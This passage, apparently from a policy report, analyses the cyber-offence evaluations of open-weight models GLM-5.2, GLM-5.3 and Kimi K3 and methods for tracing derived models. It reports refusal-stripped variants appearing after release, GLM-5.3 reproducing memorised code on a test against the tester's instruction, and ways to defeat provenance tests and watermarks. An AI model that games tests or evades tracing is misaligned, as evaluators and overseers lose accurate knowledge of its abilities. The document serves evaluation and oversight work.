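Security companies reported on the model within days. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, from the week after the release, cites tests by Semgrep, which sells software for finding flaws in code, and Graphistry, which sells tools for investigating attacks. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the numbers. Semgrep asked models to find a type of flaw that lets one user open another user's records. It scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported flaws that are real) with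 recall R (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own product scored 53% to 61%. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus running inside Graphistry's software solved 35.

Each company sells the software that performed best in its tests, and both compared combinations of model and software, so their results are weak evidence about the models alone. They also measured work that defenders do every day. SecureWorld nevertheless ran a headline saying that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, saying it could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and had given it only to trusted defenders.

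CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which is closer to an attack. This public test from Carnegie Mellon University covers 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Grading software runs the exploit and checks for 16 achievements, the most serious of which is running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had reported no cyber scores of its own.

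GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten of the problems, so refusals do not explain its low score. It mostly could not write the exploits. But CAISI tested the weights as Z.ai had shipped them, with Z.ai's recommended settings, so the score does not cover the modified versions that people could make.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures GLM-5.2's lag as the number of months between its release and that of a closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry an attack through many steps, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months.

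One of the simulated networks, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A full-length run cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled partway because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

AISI acknowledged that it had probably slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities. It also warned that the delay could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The delay would still have worked well as a forecast, since four to seven months after April is August to November, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August.

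There had been other hints. In May, Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared GLM-5 with GLM-5.1, an update built on the same base model. GLM-5.1 matched Claude Opus across the board, and Iozzo concluded that post-training mattered more than architecture. In June, Axios reported that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, had said publicly that the company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year. Either hint was a reason for testers to ask what GLM-5.2 could do with more training, as well as what it could already do.

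### What Z.ai changed

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". These are some of the scores it gives for the two models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE: programming tasks | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed out of 869, shorter time limit | 29 | 105 |
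| ExploitGym, longer time limit | 39 | 130 |
| ExploitBench: exploits for V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% |

GLM-5.3 improved modestly at finding flaws and greatly at exploiting them. It still trailed Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology company, notes that Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym time limits for each model's speed, so they are not clock time. Z.ai's notes do not list GLM-5.2 among the models it ran on the two exploit tests, so the scores on those tests may come from different set-ups. However, outside testers later found a gain of about the same size on ExploitBench.

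In the model card, Z.ai calls the new cyber skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if practice at finding flaws carried over to exploiting them.

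If general practice at programming and other long tasks is enough to improve a model's hacking, as OpenAI's explanation of gpt-oss's weak hacking scores suggests, a derivative could get better at hacking without any mention of it on the model card. People watching derivatives could then miss the change. If the skill requires practice on cyber tasks, an attacker has to build or obtain those tasks first. GLM-5.3 improved at programming and exploitation together, which fits OpenAI's explanation but does not show which gain caused the other.

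When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it withheld the weights but promised to release them in about two weeks. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. KrASIA reports that it restricted the most sensitive cyber functions to these partners and verified users. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety to justify delaying an open release.

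The weights came out on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement. In the meantime, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training are part of the weights, and uploaders soon offered variants with the refusals removed. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

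Its licence requires any company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a Z.ai security review before offering the model to customers as a service. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but none over an attacker who runs the model on a few rented machines.

### The outside tests, including one that nearly failed

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic noted in their 29 September report. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it helps that government testers also found a large jump.

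In the first test by Japan's AI Safety Institute, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that GLM-5.3 never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 problems, so any exploit it wrote for them would have scored nothing. The institute changed three settings that govern how the test software handles the model's reasoning and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, nearly fourteen times its first score.

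| Tester, on ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% |
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |

CAISI's higher figure for GLM-5.3 comes from the best of three tries at each problem, while the Japanese institute allowed one. Apart from the failed run, the testers agree closely. With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of exploit on eight problems, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. Running all 41 problems cost an estimated $679 in usage fees and took about 74 hours.

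The corrected settings raised GLM-5.2's score by only a fifth, from 2.80 to 3.37. Testers therefore cannot correct for poor elicitation by adding a standard margin to every score, because the same mistake can barely lower one model's score and hide nearly all of another's ability. The Japanese institute had a reason to check its logs, since others had already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at this. A tester who got 0.61 from an obscure derivative would probably have recorded the model as weak and not investigated further. The institute also warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it.

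Other mistakes make models look more capable than they are. In a separate test, the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately inserted into open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. ExploitBench could have a similar problem because the flaws it uses, and their fixes, are public. It also tests V8 without the other protections of a real browser, so a full score does not show that a model can break into someone's computer.

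Memory is a less likely explanation for Irregular's main result. Its test suite, CyScenarioBench, has 13 attacks on simulated networks in which the model must choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported on 29 October that this was the strongest performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had already tested GLM-5.2 on the same suite and found it strongest on shorter, self-contained problems.

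Put in order of date, the reports show how quickly each kind of evidence became available.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Time since that model's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or 16 June | GLM-5.2's weights | – |
| Late June | Semgrep's and Graphistry's tests | About a week |
| 8 July | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | About three weeks |
| July | AISI's estimate of the delay | About a month |
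| 14 August | Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3 | 11 days before |
| 25 August | GLM-5.3's weights | – |
| 17 September | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 | 23 days |
| 29 September | Anthropic's test | 35 days |
| 29 October | News of Irregular's test | 65 days |
| 30 October | The Japanese institute's corrected test | 66 days |

CAISI's July report includes a stock-market value from 17 July, so the public may have seen it later than its cover date suggests. An earlier study by the Japanese institute, published on 2 October, covered GLM-5.2 and found that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By that date, GLM-5.3 had been on the hub for more than five weeks.

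The earliest evidence of the new ability came from Z.ai, which had commercial reasons to advertise it. So v, the chance that a failed inability claim becomes public, was close to 1 for this modification. An intelligence agency that had trained the same base model to the same level would not have announced it.

### Whether an outsider could have done the same

GLM-5.3 shows that GLM-5.2's base model could support far more skill at writing exploits than GLM-5.2 displayed. Whether that refutes the imagined claim from June depends on the budget b, data d and skill s that the claim assumed for people who might modify the weights. Z.ai had an expert team, its own data and large computers. If making GLM-5.3 required a company like Z.ai, a claim limited to criminals with modest means would have held until August.

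Which weights people could download also matters. CAISI found two versions of the finished GLM-5.2 assistant on Hugging Face, one compressed and one uncompressed, and ran the compressed one. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the underlying base model, and the GLM-5.3 card does not say whether the company ever published that base. Without it, an outsider would have had to continue training from the finished GLM-5.2. Most fine-tunes are made this way, and starting from the finished model has the advantage that it can already program and use tools. But Z.ai's result does not guarantee that training from the finished model would produce gains as large.

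Z.ai's model card gives no figure for the computing that the new post-training took. The dates allow a rough check on what an outsider could have bought. Between 16 June and the announcement on 14 August there were 59 days, or 1,416 hours. At the illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour used earlier for gpt-oss, a budget of B dollars rents this many GPUs for the whole period:

G = B / (2 × 1,416)

That is about 350 GPUs for $1 million and 3,500 for $10 million. Retraining all of a model's weights usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, so GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights would need about 12 terabytes, or 150 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the text being processed. The attacker in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss had a seven-figure budget and could therefore have afforded to train a model this size for two months. Nobody outside Z.ai can say whether that would have been enough,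 because the company may have used many more GPUs or started long before June.

Much of the necessary know-how was freely available. Z.ai used slime and SAO, two open-source post-training tools, according to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, had already described a form of reinforcement learning that is much more efficient because the model's practice attempts run separately from the updates to its weights. The model practised on custom programming challenges in simulated developer workstations. The challenges and simulations would have been harder to obtain, since noze's list of what Z.ai released includes only weights. But Z.ai had AI agents create the simulations, and an outsider could try the same with agents on the market.

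Few outsiders seem to retrain models this large, at least in public. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 has shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 quantised copies, but only three declared fine-tunes.

Here the strongest actor willing to share its results was Z.ai itself. Once it had published GLM-5.3, a criminal group could get a model with these skills without millions of dollars or a training team. It makes no difference to people defending against attacks whether GLM-5.3 descends from the exact weights released in June or only from the base model, though in the second case it is not strictly a derivative of the June weights.

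A low score for GLM-5.2 as shipped was weak evidence about how capable further training could make it. To estimate that, CAISI or AISI would have had to train the model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. With less work, testers could instead record how much each new round of post-training adds to a given base model, as Iozzo did with GLM-5.1, and assume that the next round could add at least as much.

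### Kimi K3 and the limits of a quick test

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open alternative that summer. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service from 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together and reported their results on 23 July. Unlike the later test results for GLM-5.3, these results came out while the developer could still have withheld the weights.

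UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best closed models:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench problems on which the model ran code of its choice | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
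| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: complete attacks | – | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Three weeks later, Z.ai turned the base of the weaker model, GLM-5.2, into a much better exploit writer. Someone using these scores to decide which open model to watch would have chosen K3. A released model's score depends on both what its base can support and how much of that the developer has already developed, and K3's lead over GLM-5.2 could have come from either.

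The result of 0 in 41 sounds stronger than it is. If the 41 problems were a random sample of similar ones, K3's true success rate on a single try could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 7%

at the 95% confidence level. This figure covers only the bad luck of the draw. It makes no allowance for better software around the model, more attempts or further training, any of which could raise the rate itself.

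AISI and CAISI called the test preliminary and said they could run only some of their evaluations because of how K3 was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

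The test may have under-elicited K3, meaning that the model could have done more with better preparation. Later results give this some support. In Z.ai's comparison on ExploitGym, a longer time limit alone raised the number of tasks K3 solved from 36 to 70 out of 869. The GLM-5.3 tests in Japan also show that a few settings can hide much of a model's ability. But neither example proves that AISI and CAISI made a comparable mistake with K3, and a modest gain from extra time would not have brought it level with the leading closed models.

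K3's one complete attack on The Last Ones matters more than its average of 17 steps for any claim about what the model cannot do. AISI and CAISI concluded from that attack that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate path for the attacker, but an attacker can try more than once. If each run has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent runs is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Because there were only ten runs, the true success rate could easily be a few per cent or above 40%.

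### Six weeks without a known serious attack

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued that the evidence did not justify the level of alarm about GLM-5.3. More than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

A model that writes better exploits might not bring a wave of attacks. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2, but that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had seen was not very good. Baker thought criminals wanted to use AI at scale but did not yet have the skill. Saxe adds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, which would mean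 that better exploits alone would change little. Saxe is more worried about agents that criminals run privately and use for many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to expanding their access to it.

Defenders could use the same models. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its own systems.

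The main reply to Lambert is that few attacks can be traced to a particular model. An attacker can run GLM-5.2 locally "with zero visibility to any provider or defender", as Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios. The stolen data or encrypted files that a victim finds look the same whichever model helped write the exploit. For a serious attack with GLM-5.3 to appear in Lambert's evidence by early October, someone had to carry it out, the victim had to discover and disclose it, and an investigator had to identify the model, all within six weeks.

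Suppose, for illustration, that GLM-5.3 enables serious attacks, and that the probabilities of these three steps are 50%, 30% and 10%. The chance of a public attribution by 6 October is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5%. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the model enables such attacks should still be 49.6% confident after six weeks without a public attribution.

Lambert's argument is stronger against predictions of immediate disaster, because a sudden wave of major break-ins would have been visible even if nobody could name the model behind it. The argument is weak evidence about quieter use, and it has no bearing on what GLM-5.3 can do, which the testers measured directly. Even when investigators find that an attacker used AI, they may not learn which model it was. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated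 attack on Taiwan's government, but Axios did not name a model in its report of the finding.

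## DeepSeek-R1: tracing distilled models and undeclared descendants

Z.ai named the base model behind GLM-5.3, so testers knew which weights had supported the new abilities. Other developers do not name the model they started from, and some models learned their skills from a teacher model whose weights they do not contain. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, it counts against an inability claim only once someone links it to the model the claim covers.

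### Six models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 together with six smaller models. It made these by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on 800,000 text samples generated with R1. DeepSeek declared both the teacher and the student in each model's name, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The table gives some of the percentage scores from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

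| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek trained one of the two 32-billion-weight Qwen models by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, but it scored about 26 points lower on AIME than the other, which was trained only to imitate R1. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the six distilled models and expected that it would improve them substantially, so others could get higher scores from them.

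A distilled model shares no weights with its teacher because only text passes between them. R1-Distill-Llama-8B began with Llama's weights, and fine-tuning on R1's output adjusted them to make its answers more like R1's. R1's 671 billion weights could not have been copied because the two models have different architectures. Comparing the weights would correctly identify the model as a Llama and show no sign of R1.

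Distillation can therefore undermine claims about the student as well as the teacher. Suppose Meta had claimed in 2024 that nobody with a modest budget could get its 8-billion-weight Llama to solve half of the AIME problems. The claim might have been sound until another company released a better teacher. R1's weights are open too, so anyone can use them to generate training text on other subjects without a host having a record of the requests.

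### A model name in Cursor's traffic

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming software, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on another developer's weights. According to VentureBeat, within hours a developer known as Fynn routed the software's traffic through a debugging program and found the underlying model's name in a request. The model was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who had examined Composer 2.

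Both companies confirmed that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a 20 March post, reproduced by Willison (2026), and said that Cursor was using K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor acknowledged the base model after users pressed it for an explanation. According to Dataconomy, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" to have left K2.5 out of the announcement. There is no evidence here that Cursor stole the model or broke its licence.

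*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor built its model from K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor chose K2.5 after comparing base models on coding knowledge and on how efficiently they ran. It continued pretraining the model on a large collection of text, mostly code. Then it used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a close imitation of its own product, updating all of the weights.

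Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing to modify K2.5's weights as Moonshot had used to produce them. Developers usually assume that a derivative takes much less computing than the original, and a claim that covers only derivatives made within a small computing budget b would not cover this one.

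K2.5's family tree on Hugging Face could not have shown the connection, because Cursor runs Composer 2 on servers and never gives customers the weights. The connection was discovered only because Cursor had left a name in its traffic, which a company that wanted to hide the origin could have changed in minutes.

### Testing two sets of weights for a common origin

When both models' weights are available, a tester can compare them for signs of a shared origin. A model's weights start as random numbers, and training changes them but leaves traces of their starting values. Two models trained separately from scratch would almost never share these traces. The simplest check is to subtract one model's weights from the other's and measure the size of the difference, but it is hard to know how small the difference must be to indicate a shared origin.

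*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a symmetry of neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes a value using its own weights. Their order is arbitrary, because reordering them and adjusting the connections to match leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. Unit 1 of one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 1 than unit 700 of an independently trained model, but it is more likely to resemble unit 1 of its own fine-tune.

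Take a layer with four hidden units and two weights per unit:

| Unit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| 3 | (−0.7, 0.3) | (−0.6, 0.4) |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.9) | (0.2, −0.8) |

Compare the units row by row, square the differences and add them up. Each weight differs by 0.1, so the total is 8 × 0.01 = 0.08. Now put model A's units in every other possible order and repeat the sum. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and the best of the other 23 gives 1.84. If the models were independent, each order would be equally likely to give the smallest total, so the chance that the original order would come out best is:

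p = 1/24 ≈ 0.04

That is modest evidence from one tiny layer. If the same thing happened in all 32 layers of a model, the chance of a coincidence would be (1/24)³², or less than one in 10⁴³.

The units in a real layer can be ordered in too many ways to test them all. Zhu and colleagues first sampled 99 orders at random, which cannot give a p-value below 0.01. They then found a faster method that pairs each unit in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other and measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. On 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, the method identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used in Llama 2's original training.

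The method is easy to defeat on purpose. In the example, swapping units 1 and 3 of model B raises the row-by-row total from 0.08 to 4.64. Eight of the 24 orders now do at least as well, so p is 8/24, or about 0.33, although model B behaves exactly as before.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. Each hidden unit in most current language models has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders the units has to move both sets in the same way or the model breaks. The test matches units in one model to units in the other twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. For related models, they agree even after the units have been shuffled. The test still found the link when the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained, wider imitations. It has no mathematical guarantee against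 false alarms, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance.

This version also works on models of different sizes. It showed which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1-8B when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. But neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling, and Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher by definition. Their test did link GPT-2 with distilgpt2, a smaller model distilled from it, probably because distilgpt2's makers had also started it from some of GPT-2's layers. The R1 students, however, did not start from R1's layers.

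### From pairs to a family tree

A tester who finds that two models are related may still need to know which came first. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found a clue in the number of extreme weights. It tends to rise while a model learns from broad data and to fall while it specialises. They measure this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest:

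k = Σ E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is the weights in a layer, μ is their average, E denotes averaging, and the sum runs over the layers. If two models are close together and the later one is a specialised fine-tune, the one with the higher k is probably the parent.

To rebuild a tree, their program first groups models with similar weights. It then scores every possible parent-child link by adding the distance between the two models to a penalty if k changes in the wrong direction. Finally, it picks the lowest-scoring set of links that connects the group and gives each model except the root one parent. In a test tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them.

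The user has to tell the program whether each model was broadly trained or specialised, because the sign of the clue depends on it. Composer 2 would be a difficult case, since Cursor did both. A merged model doesn't fit the tree because it has two or more parents. Reordering the hidden units would also disrupt the distances, as it does in the small example.

### When only the outputs are available

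*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's answers, so unlike the methods above, it can be used on a hosted model such as Composer 2. The tester gives the suspect and the possible parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and counts how often both produce the same token. The tester then compares the suspect in the same way with control models that are not its ancestors. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control, the tester concludes that one derives from the other.

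They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real links (its recall). Asking more questions does not improve both figures. Suppose a model agrees with a possible parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 47%. The test statistic is:

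z = (0.50 − 0.47) / √(2 × 0.485 × 0.515 / T)

With T = 1,000 prompts, z is 1.3, below the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 3,000 prompts, z is 2.3, and the test is positive for a parent. Using more prompts makes it more certain that the three-point gap exists, but doesn't show whether it comes from descent or from two developers having trained on similar data.

Precision also depended on the controls, falling below 10% with only four drawn at random from a varied set of models. Nikolić and colleagues did not test against people who deliberately disguise a model. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a simple comparison of outputs could not reliably separate related from unrelated models. CodeLlama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's did, even though CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2 and Meta trained the original Llama separately.

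A developer that has kept a record of its training order can use stronger evidence. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measure the probability a suspect model assigns to each of a set of passages from the original training data, then check whether these probabilities rise with the passages' position in the training order. Because the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model would show no such trend, whatever it had trained on.

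The trend is tiny, with a correlation between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough passages. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data, and the p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. This took 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo models. The three clearest failures were small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their general language ability. The test also revealed that Pythia's documentation appears to list the wrong training data for one model.

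Few developers of leading open-weight models publish their training data, let alone its order. Moonshot could run the test on Composer 2 privately if it has kept its records, but outsiders could not. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result.

Researchers have also tried to identify a model from text alone, such as posts from a suspicious social media account. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most accounts produce. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to retrain several copies of its model on reshuffled data. In small experiments, the second method stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the model was originally trained on.

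| Test | What the tester needs | Reported results | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, original order of units | Both sets of weights, same architecture | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | Reordering the units, distillation |
| Zhu and colleagues, two pairings | Both sets of weights | Near-zero scores for related pairs, chance results for 141 unrelated ones | Distillation, perhaps disguises not yet tried |
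| Horwitz and colleagues | Weights of every model in the group, and the type of training | Correlation of 0.99 between distance and steps in one tree | Merging, reordering the units |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to about 3,000 prompts | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | Heavy retraining, poor controls, deliberate disguise |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, with queries | Training order, and answers or token probabilities | p at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six of over 40 cases | Retraining that also damages the model |
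| Kuditipudi and colleagues, from text alone | Training order and a large sample of text, or retrained copies | Works from a few hundred tokens with retrained copies | Short texts, moderate fine-tuning |

None of these results covers a case like Composer 2. Nikolić and colleagues worked with models at most 1/250 of its size. Cursor's training also used much more compute, relative to the original model's training, than Llemma's did, although reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts and may change the weights less than the total compute suggests. Cursor customers also can't send the bare prompts these tests use, because the software adds its own instructions and tool descriptions to each request.

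Distillation remains the largest gap in tracing a model's descendants. Casper and colleagues write that researchers have neglected it, and they see some promise in the training-order test. But the study of that test used derivatives made by fine-tuning or averaging weights, and didn't include a student model that started from different weights than its teacher. The test by Nikolić and colleagues reports at most one parent, which for a distilled Qwen model would probably be Qwen rather than DeepSeek-R1.

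### Watermarks that later training can erase

A developer can also mark a model before release to recognise its descendants later, but the mark has to be in the weights. The most common watermarks for AI text are of little use here because they depend on the program that picks each word, and anyone running open weights can use a different program.

One way to trace a model's descendants is to train the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret string. Testers can check for the string through an API, so this method would suit a hosted derivative. False alarms are very unlikely, since an unrelated model producing letters at random would match a particular ten-letter string about once in 141 trillion (26¹⁰) tries. Other researchers add a faint pattern of noise to the weights, which testers can check for only if they have the weight files. Developers can also train a model to write watermarked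 text by itself, but Zhu and colleagues cite work in which further fine-tuning weakened the watermark.

Durability is the main problem for all of these. Casper and colleagues cite tests by Gloaguen and colleagues (2025), who found that current watermarks for identifying a model's text can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning. People routinely make these changes to open models without meaning to hide anything. Some marks in the weights are fairly hard to remove, but distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them. Researchers have no standard test for combinations such as merging a model and then distilling the result.

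A surviving watermark is therefore good evidence of descent, but its absence is almost no evidence either way. Developers also can't add one to copies already downloaded. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, including R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of watermarks or any other method for tracing descendants.

### The cost of checking a whole hub

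Comparing two models takes little compute, but comparing every pair of the nearly 3 million repositories on Hugging Face would take about 4.5 trillion tests. A developer looking only for the descendants of one model would need at most 3 million. At an illustrative one minute per test, that would take one machine 5.7 years, or 100 machines three weeks. Most of the work would be moving the files, since a model with 7 billion weights usually takes up about 14 gigabytes. Hugging Face already stores the files, so it could avoid much of that work.

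Comparing the dimensions listed in models' configuration files can also make the search much smaller. This rules out most unrelated models before anyone opens the weights, though it would also rule out pruned descendants. Checking new uploads is manageable too. At the 2025 rate of about 27,000 new models a week, checking each against 100 major base models would take 2.7 million tests a week, and fewer after sorting by size. Casper and colleagues consider continuous monitoring of the whole hub impractical with current methods and infrastructure, but monitoring the descendants of a few powerful models seems feasible for the hub's owner.

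At this scale, false alarms matter as much as computing. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models would produce about 30,000 false leads in a search of 3 million, and these could easily outnumber the real descendants. Zhu and colleagues report p-values for related models so small that unrelated models would hardly ever produce one by chance, even in trillions of comparisons. It makes sense to use the weights wherever they are public and keep the output tests for hosted models already under suspicion.

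Such a search would fill many of the gaps in uploaders' model cards. It would miss derivatives that are private, hosted or distilled, and a well-funded attacker's model is likely to be one of these.
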